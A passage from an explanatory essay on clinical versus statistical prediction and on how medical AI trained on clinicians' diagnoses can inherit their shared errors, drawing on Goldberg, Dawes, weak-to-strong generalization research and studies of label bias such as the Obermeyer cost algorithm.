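The third advantage of statistical prediction is feedback. Few clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against their clients' lives years later, and those who do may misremember what they originally thought. A statistician can compare a formula's predictions with the outcomes and adjust the formula. Giving clinicians more feedback has not made them as accurate as formulas. In a 1965 study, Goldberg asked judges to tell psychosis from neurosis using scores on the MMPI questionnaire, and told them the right answer immediately after each of 861 judgments. They still did not do nearly as well as a simple sum of a few scores.

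### What counted as the right answer

All these comparisons needed a criterion, the recorded answer against which researchers scored both the clinicians and the statistical predictions. It has the same role as the label in training. Some criteria were actual outcomes. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn compared pathologists' ratings of tissue samples from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, with how long the patients lived. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to survival, but a formula that combined their ratings of nine separate features of each sample predicted survival modestly but reliably.

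Einhorn's result is directly relevant to AI trained on medical records. The pathologists saw information in the samples that helped predict survival, but their overall severity ratings did not preserve it. A formula fitted to survival recovered that information, whereas one fitted to the overall ratings would have learned to predict a number almost unrelated to how long patients lived.

Other criteria were opinions, such as the psychiatrist's diagnosis that counted as the right answer in Goldberg's study. The formula predicted psychiatrists' conclusions better than the judges did, but this is weaker evidence about whether those conclusions were correct. Like the model in the invented hospital, a formula fitted to those diagnoses could have gained accuracy by copying a false belief the psychiatrists shared.

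In a 1971 study of admissions at one graduate school, Dawes judged a formula against two criteria, students' later success and the admissions committee's own decisions. The formula, which used grades and other simple measures, predicted later success better than the committee did, which is evidence that it was better than the committee. Dawes also found that a cutoff score could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee went on to reject, without losing anyone it accepted. This second finding shows only that the formula could reproduce some of the committee's rejections, including any that were mistaken.

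The long record of success for statistical prediction is therefore not evidence that a formula fitted to clinicians' opinions will be accurate. A model trained on charted diagnoses is automatic, as the 1989 definition requires, but it learns how the data relate to what clinicians wrote rather than to patients' actual conditions. It would keep the advantage of consistency, but its weights would reflect clinicians' beliefs about the signs, and feedback from new records would be more diagnoses of the same kind.

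### Objections and replies

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but we then learn that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg, anyone would ignore the formula. Each such fact may be too rare to include in a formula, but there are many of them, so together they could affect a good number of patients.

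Grove and Meehl reply that the clinician and the formula can differ in accuracy only on cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and the studies show that they are not. A broken leg is also a poor model for most clinical exceptions, because nobody disputes that the leg is in a cast or that the cast limits walking. When a therapist senses that a patient has begun to improve, both the improvement and its effect on the predicted outcome are uncertain.

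The arithmetic leaves room for some good exceptions, as these invented figures for 1,000 yes-or-no predictions show:

| | Cases | Clinician right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| They disagree because of a rare, decisive fact | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| They disagree for other reasons | 170 | 55 | 115 |
| All | 1,000 | 680 | 720 |

The clinician does worse than the formula overall but is usually right about the decisive facts. A clinician who followed the formula except in those 30 cases would get 740 right, more than either alone. Grove and Meehl accept that this could happen and recommend a high threshold for overruling the formula, though they knew of no study that had tested the idea. People may find such restraint difficult, since in the few experiments Dawes and colleagues describe, those who could see and change a formula's answer did worse than the formula.

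Another objection is that formulas depend on clinicians to supply the facts. Meehl's side agreed, and recommended adding clinicians' impressions to a formula to see whether they help. Wittman's 30-item psychiatric scale, published in 1941, included whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character, a notion from Freudian theory. The scale nevertheless predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy far better than the hospital's psychiatrists did. Wittman's figures work out to about 81% correct for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists, across 343 patients. This does not show that the Freudian item was valid, because the other items could explain the scale's accuracy. Wittman would have had to test that item separately against the results of treatment to find out.

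Even those results were partly opinion, because the therapy staff decided at a meeting how much each patient had improved. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score, which would make the scale's better score more impressive. In other studies, a weak outcome measure may have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. If staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to become violent and take precautions, the violence may never happen, and a sound prediction will look wrong. The Pennsylvania parole study also had selective labels, because the researchers could check the interviewers' predictions only for prisoners whom the board released.

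Dawes and colleagues answer that critics have to invent a new excuse for each study and have no data to support any of them. This is a reasonable defense of the overall pattern, since a different accident is unlikely to have favored the formula in so many fields. It is a weaker defense of any single comparison, and developers usually train a medical model on one set of records, where missing or altered outcomes could determine the result.

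Critics also said the tasks were unrepresentative. Grove and Meehl reply that the tasks ranged from predicting cancer recovery and types of jaundice to predicting business failures and football games. But in most of them, somebody else had already chosen the question and gathered the facts. A physician with a new patient must decide what to ask and which tests to order, and the older formulas could not make those decisions.

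### Comparisons of physicians with AI

Some AI systems now do this part of the work too. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses patients step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It solved 83% of them, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). However, the test was a simulation, so no patient could recover or get worse in a way that would expose a mistake in the case as written.

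Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared two physicians' diagnoses of emergency room cases with those of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model, which dates from 2024 and is now far from the most capable, did better. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, explains that two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI. This prevented the graders from favoring their colleagues. But if they shared a false belief with whoever wrote an answer, they could still have marked that answer correct, unless a definitive test had settled the diagnosis.

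Skin cancer allows a stricter comparison, because a pathologist can examine the removed tissue under a microscope. In a 2026 *JAMA Dermatology* study by Anriot and colleagues, 652 physicians and three AI models diagnosed lesions from a set of 1,117 cases. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *Foundation AI Model Surpasses Early-Career Dermatologists but Falls Short of Experts*, expert dermatologists were correct in 74.2% of their diagnoses and the best model in 72.2%. That model did better than physicians with less than three years of experience, while an older type of neural network scored 56.7%. The value of such scores depends on how researchers confirmed each diagnosis. Physicians seldom remove lesions that look harmless, so in many collections of skin images some "benign" labels are based on follow-up or expert agreement.

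The ranking changed when the question was only whether a lesion was cancerous. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, of 0.82 for the best model and 0.65 for the human readers. The model cleared 94% of the benign lesions, which implies that it caught only about 70% of the cancers. Balanced accuracy weights these two rates equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than removing a harmless mole. The human readers raised more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and the most experienced readers had the highest sensitivity.

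## Statistical models that copy a clinician's judgment

Training a model on charted diagnoses fits it to clinicians' opinions. Psychologists were doing the same thing on a small scale by the 1960s, with equations simple enough to show which parts of a clinician's judgment end up in the copy. They did this because they could fit a formula to an experienced clinician's judgments even when nobody had recorded what happened to the patients.

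The clinician first rates many patients from a fixed list of scores. A researcher then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores match the clinician's ratings as closely as possible. This method, which older papers call "bootstrapping", produces a model of the clinician without using the patients' true conditions. If training preserves false associations (the third premise), the model should repeat the clinician's systematic mistakes even where it is more accurate overall than the clinician.

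### Copies of 29 psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) built models of 29 clinical psychologists' judgments, using data that Paul Meehl had gathered in the 1950s. The psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only each patient's scores on 11 MMPI scales. The patients' own clinics had diagnosed each of them with either psychosis, which involves losing contact with reality, or neurosis, which does not. Goldberg fitted one model to each psychologist's ratings and another to the average of all 29, then compared the ratings and the models' predictions with the clinics' diagnoses.

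| Source of the predictions | Correlation with the clinic's diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 25 of 29 cases, and no psychologist beat their model by more than about 0.01. Even when Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the models did better than the psychologists they copied.

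The last figure in the table is slightly inflated, because Goldberg fitted that sum to the same patients used to test it. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reports a fairer test, in which a formula that used only five of the scales, with weights fitted to different patients, had a correlation of 0.44 with these patients' diagnoses. That is still well above any figure for the psychologists as a group or for the model of their average.

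Models that copy people's judgment have also outperformed those people at other tasks. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 80 psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, and every one of them did worse than the model. The only published exception Dawes knew of involved bank loan officers, who correctly classified 74% of firms as solvent or headed for bankruptcy, compared with 72% for their models. When Goldberg rescaled some skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, the models outperformed most of the officers.

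### The lens model equation

Kenneth Hammond and colleagues worked out in 1964 how a judge's accuracy depends on the judge's weights and consistency. They compared the available facts to a lens through which the judge sees the patient. In the form that Goldberg used, the lens model equation is

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

where

- r is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the diagnoses;
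- Re is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the scores (the "e" stands for environment);
- Rs is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them, which is the psychologist's model (the "s" stands for subject);
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums, so it is 1 when the psychologist's weights work as well as the best ones;
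- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the psychologist makes valid use of patterns that no weighted sum can express.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The first term of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. They add up to 0.29, which matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding and averaging.

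The model of a psychologist is itself a weighted sum, so its Rs is 1 and the second part disappears, leaving G·Re = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Copying gained about 0.07 by making the ratings perfectly consistent and lost about 0.05 by discarding valid patterns. The gain comes from removing individual noise, such as when a tired or bored psychologist might rate the same scores differently.

Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists removes most of that noise, so a model that copies the average has little left to remove. Rs for the average rating was 0.89, so making it perfectly consistent added less than 0.04, while discarding the valid patterns again subtracted about 0.05. The model was therefore slightly worse than the average itself.

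### Shared misweighting

The model of the average rating reached only 0.33, although the same 11 scores could have given 0.46. Individual noise cannot explain this gap, because the model makes no random errors. The model and the best possible predictor are both weighted sums of the scores, so they differ only in their weights. G for the average rating was 0.72, and 0.72 × 0.46 is 0.33, so the whole gap comes from the psychologists' weights.

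Averaging across the psychologists raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72. If they had made different mistakes in weighting the scales, averaging should have canceled most of those mistakes and brought G close to 1. Most of the weighting error was therefore shared, and the model preserved it.

Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser had predicted this in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes. They were discussing a proposal to have a computer learn to assign people to jobs from decision makers' past assignments. They expected the computer to be somewhat more accurate than the decision makers, because it would not copy their fluctuations in standards and attention, or their personal quirks if several of them supplied the examples. But if the decision makers had "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", the computer would weight that information wrongly too.

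Goldberg's figures do not show which misconceptions the psychologists had. They may have given too much weight to a valid scale or some weight to a useless one, and only the second mistake would be an invalid association. There is more direct evidence about the patterns they looked for. Psychologists widely believed that adding up the scores would miss the patterns that distinguish psychosis from neurosis. Ganzach reports that Goldberg later tested 65 pattern rules that clinicians commonly used. Only one was significantly related to what the best weighted sum had left unexplained, which is no better than chance. Some of the other 64 may still have had some validity, but only by repeating information already in the weighted sum.

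C was above zero, so the psychologists did use some patterns correctly, and Ganzach identified two of them. Two patients may have the same average on the scales related to psychosis, one with moderate scores throughout and the other with one very high and one low score. The uneven scores are stronger evidence of psychosis, because clinics would diagnose it from a single strong symptom. A similar rule held for the neurotic scales. Adding both rules to the five-scale formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46. The psychologists also relied on a third pattern, which had no such relation to the diagnoses.

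A weighted sum cannot copy any of these three patterns, but a neural network could learn them all from enough ratings. A more flexible model would therefore copy more of the clinicians' skill and more of their mistakes than Goldberg's equations did.

### Diagnoses that depended on the test

The clinic's diagnosis was itself a judgment. According to Ganzach, clinic staff based it mainly on the patient's past and present behavior, and to some extent on psychological tests. The staff had the MMPI results when they diagnosed 469 of the 861 patients, and did not have them for 300. There is no record of whether they had them for the other 92. Psychologists call a criterion contaminated when it depends partly on the test meant to predict it.

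Contamination can make a shared error look like accuracy. If the clinic staff and Meehl's psychologists both wrongly treated a high score on some scale as a sign of psychosis, they would agree more often without being more accurate.

Goldberg gives results for each of seven samples of patients, and marks the three in which the diagnosis was uncontaminated. Averaging the samples, weighted by their number of patients, gives these correlations with the diagnosis:

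| | Staff had the MMPI results | Staff did not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 469 | 300 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Five-scale formula | 0.48 | 0.34 |

All four did worse when the staff had not seen the test, but the psychologists' correlation fell more (about 40%) than the formula's (about 30%). The copies beat the psychologists in all three contaminated samples but did slightly worse than them on average in the uncontaminated ones. That reversal is weak evidence because it comes from a single sample of 181 patients. The copies did better than the psychologists in the other two uncontaminated samples, which were small.

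The psychologists' way of reading the test agreed much better with the diagnosis when the staff who made the diagnosis had read the test too. The match between the psychologists' weights and the weights that best predicted the diagnosis (G) was 0.50 in a contaminated sample of 166, where the staff had read the test, and 0.24 in the uncontaminated sample of 181. The test was about equally informative in both samples, since the best weighted sum had a correlation with the diagnosis of 0.49 in the contaminated sample and 0.55 in the uncontaminated one. We would expect this pattern if the staff and the psychologists read the test with the same beliefs.

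Another possible explanation is that the samples came from different institutions. Some may have had patients who were easier to tell apart, or staff who drew the line between psychosis and neurosis differently. The five-scale formula also did unusually badly in the sample of 181, which suggests that this sample differed in some other way. In a proper test, the same clinic would have diagnosed similar patients with and without the MMPI results.

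Today's clinical records are usually closer to the contaminated samples. The clinician who enters a diagnosis has normally seen the test results, vital signs and history that the developer later uses as inputs, so a model can predict the charted diagnosis more accurately by weighting those facts as the clinician did.

### Random and equal weights

Goldberg thought that a copy succeeds because it keeps a clinician's valid strategy and applies it consistently. Robyn Dawes gave much the same explanation in 1971 but withdrew it the next year. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports an experiment in which a research assistant built 10,000 weighted sums with random weights for each of several prediction tasks. Only the direction of each measure was fixed in advance, so that a higher value always counted toward the outcome it was expected to predict.

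On the MMPI data, sums with random weights had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for models of the psychologists and 0.34 for sums that weighted every scale equally. In the Illinois study of grades, the students' predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with actual grades, compared with 0.50 for models of the students, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights. Models of people's judgments clearly beat random weights in only one of the five comparisons, a laboratory task in which people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses.

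Dawes explained that different weighted sums of the same measures usually rank people in similar ways if each measure's weight has the same sign in every sum. If X and Y are two unrelated measures on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is higher still when X and Y are positively related, as test scores and grades are. The models that copied experts therefore gained mostly from the experts' choice of measures and of the direction in which each one counts, and little from their exact weights.

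Because weighted sums are robust to errors in the weights, a model can include an invalid sign and lose little accuracy. Suppose two unrelated signs each have a correlation of 0.40 with a disease. Their equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.57 with it. If a clinician adds a third sign that is unrelated to the disease and to the other signs, the correlation falls to 0.53 when the false sign gets half the weight of each of the others, and to 0.46 when it gets equal weight. A model that copied the half-weighted false sign would still predict the disease almost as well as one without it, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably not notice. But the model would overestimate the risk of patients with the false sign and underestimate the risk of patients without it.

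### Models that outperform their teachers

The equations of the 1970s were fitted only to clinicians' ratings. A modern neural network may have learned from a huge amount of other material before it is trained on clinicians' labels, and could in principle use that knowledge to give an answer that differs from the label.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with language models that are long out of date. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. For example, if the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

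On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from labels from a GPT-2-level model. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training loss to reward GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even those that contradicted the labels. Student models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer.

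Burns and colleagues think this works because the larger model has already learned much of what the task requires, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do. The students still copied some of their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. However, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which suggests that a more powerful learner doesn't necessarily copy its teacher more faithfully.

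How much a student copied its teacher's errors depended heavily on the kind of error. In one experiment with science questions, the researchers compared two sets of labels with equal accuracy. The errors in one set came from a simple model that used only some of the features available to the student. The student could therefore reproduce them exactly, and it improved very little on its teacher. In the other set, the researchers flipped labels at random, and the student became substantially more accurate than the labels. They also flipped the labels of the longest questions, which tied the errors to a single visible feature, much as a false diagnostic sign does. The student learned those errors much faster than it learned the ordinary mistakes of a small model.

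The most extreme test added a sentence to each question giving the teacher's answer as an opinion. Students recovered about 20% of the gap on the original tasks, but almost none of it when this sentence was added. Even with the reward for confidence, the average share recovered fell from about 80% to 5%. A clinical note that mentions the physician's suspicion gives a model a similar hint about the label.

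A model may also copy clinicians' errors more easily than those of a small language model. Burns and colleagues warn that models trained on human writing are likely to be good at predicting what people will think, and so may imitate human mistakes more readily than the paper's experiments suggest. But the training data for such a model may also include research that disproves a false diagnostic sign, whereas Goldberg's equations could not draw on any such evidence.

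A model can also outperform the people it learns from, without any outside knowledge, if those people make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games by players below a certain rating. A setting called temperature controlled how the models chose their own moves. At a temperature of 1, a model plays each move with the probability it predicts for the players, and near 0 it always plays the move with the highest predicted probability. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at a level of about 1500 when the temperature was near 0.

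Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote among the players. Weak players all blunder sometimes, but they seldom all make the same blunder. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that exactly matches the players' mixture of moves cannot beat the best of them, because its average result equals the average of theirs. To do better, a model has to favor the popular moves. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers attribute this to less variety in the players' moves, and they confirmed the lower variety in positions that occurred often enough to measure.

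A vote among clinicians yields the correct diagnosis only if that diagnosis is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 40% of clinicians diagnose a certain set of signs correctly and the rest are evenly split between two wrong diagnoses, at 30% each. A model that always names the most common diagnosis will be right every time. If the other 60% all give the same wrong diagnosis because they believe in the same false sign, the model will be wrong every time, even though the average clinician is just as accurate as in the first case.

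*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that this kind of denoising works as long as the errors are uncorrelated. It also describes two other ways for a model to surpass its teachers. The model can draw on different specialists, provided that they mostly produce data within their own fields, and it can combine knowledge that no single teacher has put together. If cardiologists knew that a supposed sign of heart disease was worthless and wrote most of the notes about it, a model could learn this from them even though other physicians believed in the sign, but not if the cardiologists shared that belief.

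Most later explanations of how a student model outperforms its teacher require it to copy the teacher imperfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several reasons the copy might be imperfect that earlier theories had assumed: the student can represent more than the teacher, faces stronger limits on its weights, or stops training before it has absorbed all the errors. It adds that a student with few examples may lack the capacity to reproduce the teacher exactly. None of these offers much protection against learning a false diagnostic sign from medical records, because a single sign is simple to learn and the records may cover millions of patients.

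More data does not solve the problem. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match an accurate teacher can benefit because the teacher's answers are less noisy than the original data, but a student of a systematically wrong teacher can inherit the error however much data it has. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple linear models, likewise found that the student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but what the teacher cannot represent limits the student's performance. Something similar happened to Goldberg's model of the average psychologist, which had no noise and still fell short of 0.46.

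Both the teacher's yes-or-no answers and its probabilities matter. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher needs to be well calibrated, and the clinicians in the invented hospital were not.

Researchers have proposed ways to limit the effect of bad labels on a student. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where the teacher and the training data are both systematically biased, and suggests retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This should help when the student has another source of information that lowers its confidence in the biased labels. But if every clinician who supplied labels believed in the same false sign, the student might be most confident about the patients they misdiagnosed. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn which of a teacher's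 labels to trust, and notes that students with weak teachers still generally do worse than models trained on correct answers.

A developer who instead trains a model on the most accurate clinicians' diagnoses may not get the most accurate model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a student model reproduces some of its teacher's errors and filters out others. Suppose that careless clinicians mislabel 20% of patients at random, while careful ones mislabel only 10%, always by diagnosing healthy people who have a sign with no diagnostic value. If the records contain enough information to determine the diagnosis, a model could learn to diagnose correctly from a large number of the careless labels. More labels from the careful clinicians would only teach it their false association more precisely.

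## Training on clinicians' judgments and training on patient outcomes

To avoid copying clinicians' mistakes, a developer can train a model on something other than their diagnoses, but most labels in medical records mix opinion and fact. The damage from a false belief about a sign depends on how the belief affects the label, and on whether the resulting errors are equally common in all patients or occur mostly in those with the sign.

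### Labels from opinion to event

| Label | What it records | How a false belief about a sign can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing code | What the hospital or clinic charged for | Through the diagnosis behind the charge |
| Charted diagnosis | One clinician's conclusion | Directly, because the clinician saw the sign |
| Specialist's reading | An expert's view of an image, tracing or tissue sample | Directly, if specialists hold the belief |
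| Panel consensus | What several experts agreed on | Directly, if most of the panel hold the belief |
| Definitive test | A finding that normally settles the diagnosis | Through the choice of whom to test |
| Patient's report | Symptoms as the patient feels them | Through the questions clinicians ask |
| Death | Whether and when the patient died | Through the treatment the patient received |

Billing codes have their own errors because payment rules influence them. *The Inefficacy of Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Healthcare (2026)* cites a US government review which found that 42% of Medicare claims for a common class of visits in 2010 had the wrong code, some too high and some too low. Those codes describe how demanding a visit was, so the figure is not an error rate for diagnoses, but it shows that a code can be wrong even when the clinician was right about the patient.

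Even the labels near the bottom of the table involve some judgment. A cardiologist decides from images whether an artery is blocked. Whether a patient died needs little interpretation, but the cause on the death certificate is usually a physician's opinion.

Medical AI has often been trained on specialists' readings, including for heart tracings and digital pathology. In slides from a 2023 talk, published by the hospital research consortium MPOG (2023), Ziad Obermeyer asked how AI could instead learn "from nature, not humans".

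Even a label that involves no opinion can measure the wrong thing. Death, for example, is an accurate label but almost useless for identifying patients with migraines.

### How errors in the label reach the model

Let p(x) be the true probability of disease among patients whose recorded facts are x. Suppose that a share a of healthy patients wrongly receive a positive label (the false-positive rate), and a share b of sick patients wrongly receive a negative one (the false-negative rate). The positive labels then come from the sick patients whom the label catches and the healthy ones it wrongly includes:

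P(label | x) = (1 − b)·p(x) + a·(1 − p(x))

Collecting the terms gives a + (1 − a − b)·p(x), and training pushes the model's predictions toward this quantity rather than toward p(x).

If a and b are the same for all patients and add up to less than 1, the label's probability rises in a straight line with the true risk, so both rank patients in the same order. With a = 2% and b = 30%, a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of 8.8%, and one at 40% gets 29.2%. Both predictions are too low. A developer who knew a and b could recover the true risks by subtracting a from each prediction and dividing the result by 1 − a − b. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) studies corrections of this kind for models that learn from an imperfect stand-in for the outcome.

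Evenly spread label errors also make a model look worse than it is. If 10% of patients have the disease and the error rates are as above, a model with an AUC of 0.85 for the disease itself will score only about 0.77 against the labels. In the invented hospital, the label errors made a worthless model look better than it was, with a score of 0.72.

With an illusory correlation, however, the error rates depend on the sign. The invented hospital's clinicians diagnosed 54 of the 180 healthy patients with the sign and 6 of the 20 sick ones, so a was 0.30 and b was 0.70. Among patients without the sign, they diagnosed 36 of 720 healthy patients and 4 of 80 sick ones, so a was 0.05 and b was 0.95. In both groups a + b equals 1, so the true risk drops out of the formula, leaving only a. The model therefore learned how readily the clinicians made the diagnosis in each group, but nothing about which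 patients were sick.

Even skilled clinicians can produce labels that reverse the ranking of patients by risk. Suppose the true risk of a disease is 8% for patients with a certain sign and 12% for those without it, but clinicians believe the sign is a warning. They diagnose 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy among patients with the sign, but only 60% of the sick and 2% of the healthy among the rest. As a result, 15.6% of patients with the sign are diagnosed, compared with 9.0% of those without it, so a model trained on the diagnoses will rank patients with the sign as higher risk even though their true risk is lower.

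The model can still use other signs correctly in this example. If a and b are constant within the group of patients who have the sign, and within the group who do not, the model can rank patients correctly within each group. Ranking errors occur only between patients in different groups, which is one reason an overall accuracy figure may not reveal them.

False positives matter most when a disease is rare, because nearly every patient is healthy. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and clinicians detect 80% of the cases. If the false-positive rate is 1% for most patients but 3% for those with a sign that doesn't predict the disease, clinicians will diagnose 1.8% of patients without the sign and 3.8% of patients with it. The sign seems to double the risk, although the clinicians made only two extra mistakes for every 100 healthy patients who had it.

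In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets, two of them collections of medical images. They changed some positive labels to negative for one disadvantaged group, such as women in a set of chest X-rays or people with dark skin in a set of skin photographs. This raised b for that group only. They then tested the models on unaltered labels. Separately, they removed some or all of the group's members from the training data. Removing people increased unfairness less than is usually assumed. The altered labels could do far more harm, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group.

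A model can learn a false diagnostic sign without such indirect clues, because the sign is already one of its inputs. The experiments only partly address this problem, since they simulated missed diagnoses but not false alarms and treated the original labels as correct.

### A stroke model that learned who sees a doctor

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used hospital records to predict which emergency patients would have a stroke. The strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, as expected. They also included accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, screening for colon cancer and acute sinusitis, none of which is an obvious cause of stroke.

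A stroke appears in the records only if the patient notices the symptoms and seeks care, and a clinician then orders the right tests and makes the diagnosis. Someone who sees a doctor about a blocked nose or attends cancer screening is more likely to get through all these steps. The model was therefore predicting a mixture of having a stroke and using health care.

In the formula, b was lower for people who use a lot of care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone has a 1% risk of stroke, but half of strokes go unrecorded among people who avoid doctors and a tenth among those who see them often. The recorded rates will be 0.5% and 0.9%, and a past visit for sinusitis will look like a serious risk factor for stroke.

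The association between sinusitis and stroke comes from unequal recording. It can arise even if no clinician thinks that sinusitis suggests stroke, so the model is not copying a false diagnostic belief. But the model could create one if clinicians trusted it and began to look for strokes in patients with sinus trouble.

Patients sent home with an undetected stroke often return to the hospital soon afterward, so researchers can use a diagnosis at the second visit as evidence that the first clinician missed something. This label depends less on any one clinician's judgment, but it leaves out patients who did not come back.

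### Health care costs as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of label choice in medicine. It examined a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm was trained on a label that was not an opinion. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care physicians to consider those above the 55th.

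The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The number of conditions depends on clinicians' diagnoses, but Black patients were also sicker according to clinical measurements. At a given score, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher on average than White patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

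The cause was the label, which was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. The algorithm predicted this cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were. The developer had left race out of the inputs, but this did not prevent the underestimate.

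To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They and the manufacturer also tested a new label. In the company's national data on 3,695,943 patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. They kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

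Switching to a health label makes a model worse at finding expensive patients. In the researchers' experiments, the 3% of patients ranked highest by a model trained on costs accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% ranked by a model trained on health. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients may accept that loss.

In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, Autor (2025) uses this study to teach label bias and points out that labels can be right on average but too low for one group and too high for another, as the diagnoses in the invented hospital were.

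The algorithm's label accurately recorded spending, and the error came from assuming that cost measures need, not from copying a false belief about a diagnostic sign. Clinicians' beliefs may still have contributed to the gap in spending. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues mention research on physicians' perceptions of Black patients' pain tolerance, along with poverty, practical barriers to care and distrust of the health system, but they cannot tell from their data how much each factor matters. The study shows that training on events instead of opinions is not a sufficient remedy, because an event can also depend on how clinicians and hospitals treated the patient.

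### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues compared radiologists' readings of knee X-rays with patients' reports of pain. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. Their extra pain could come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage within the knee that the grade misses.

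The researchers trained a neural network to predict each knee's pain score from its X-ray alone. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people for training and development, and tested the network on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 others. In the test group, the average difference in pain between Black patients and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this difference by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

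The X-rays therefore contained information about pain that the grades left out, much as Einhorn's tissue samples contained information about survival that the pathologists' overall ratings lost. Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded learning this information. However, the main comparison was with the radiologists' grades, not with a network trained to reproduce them.

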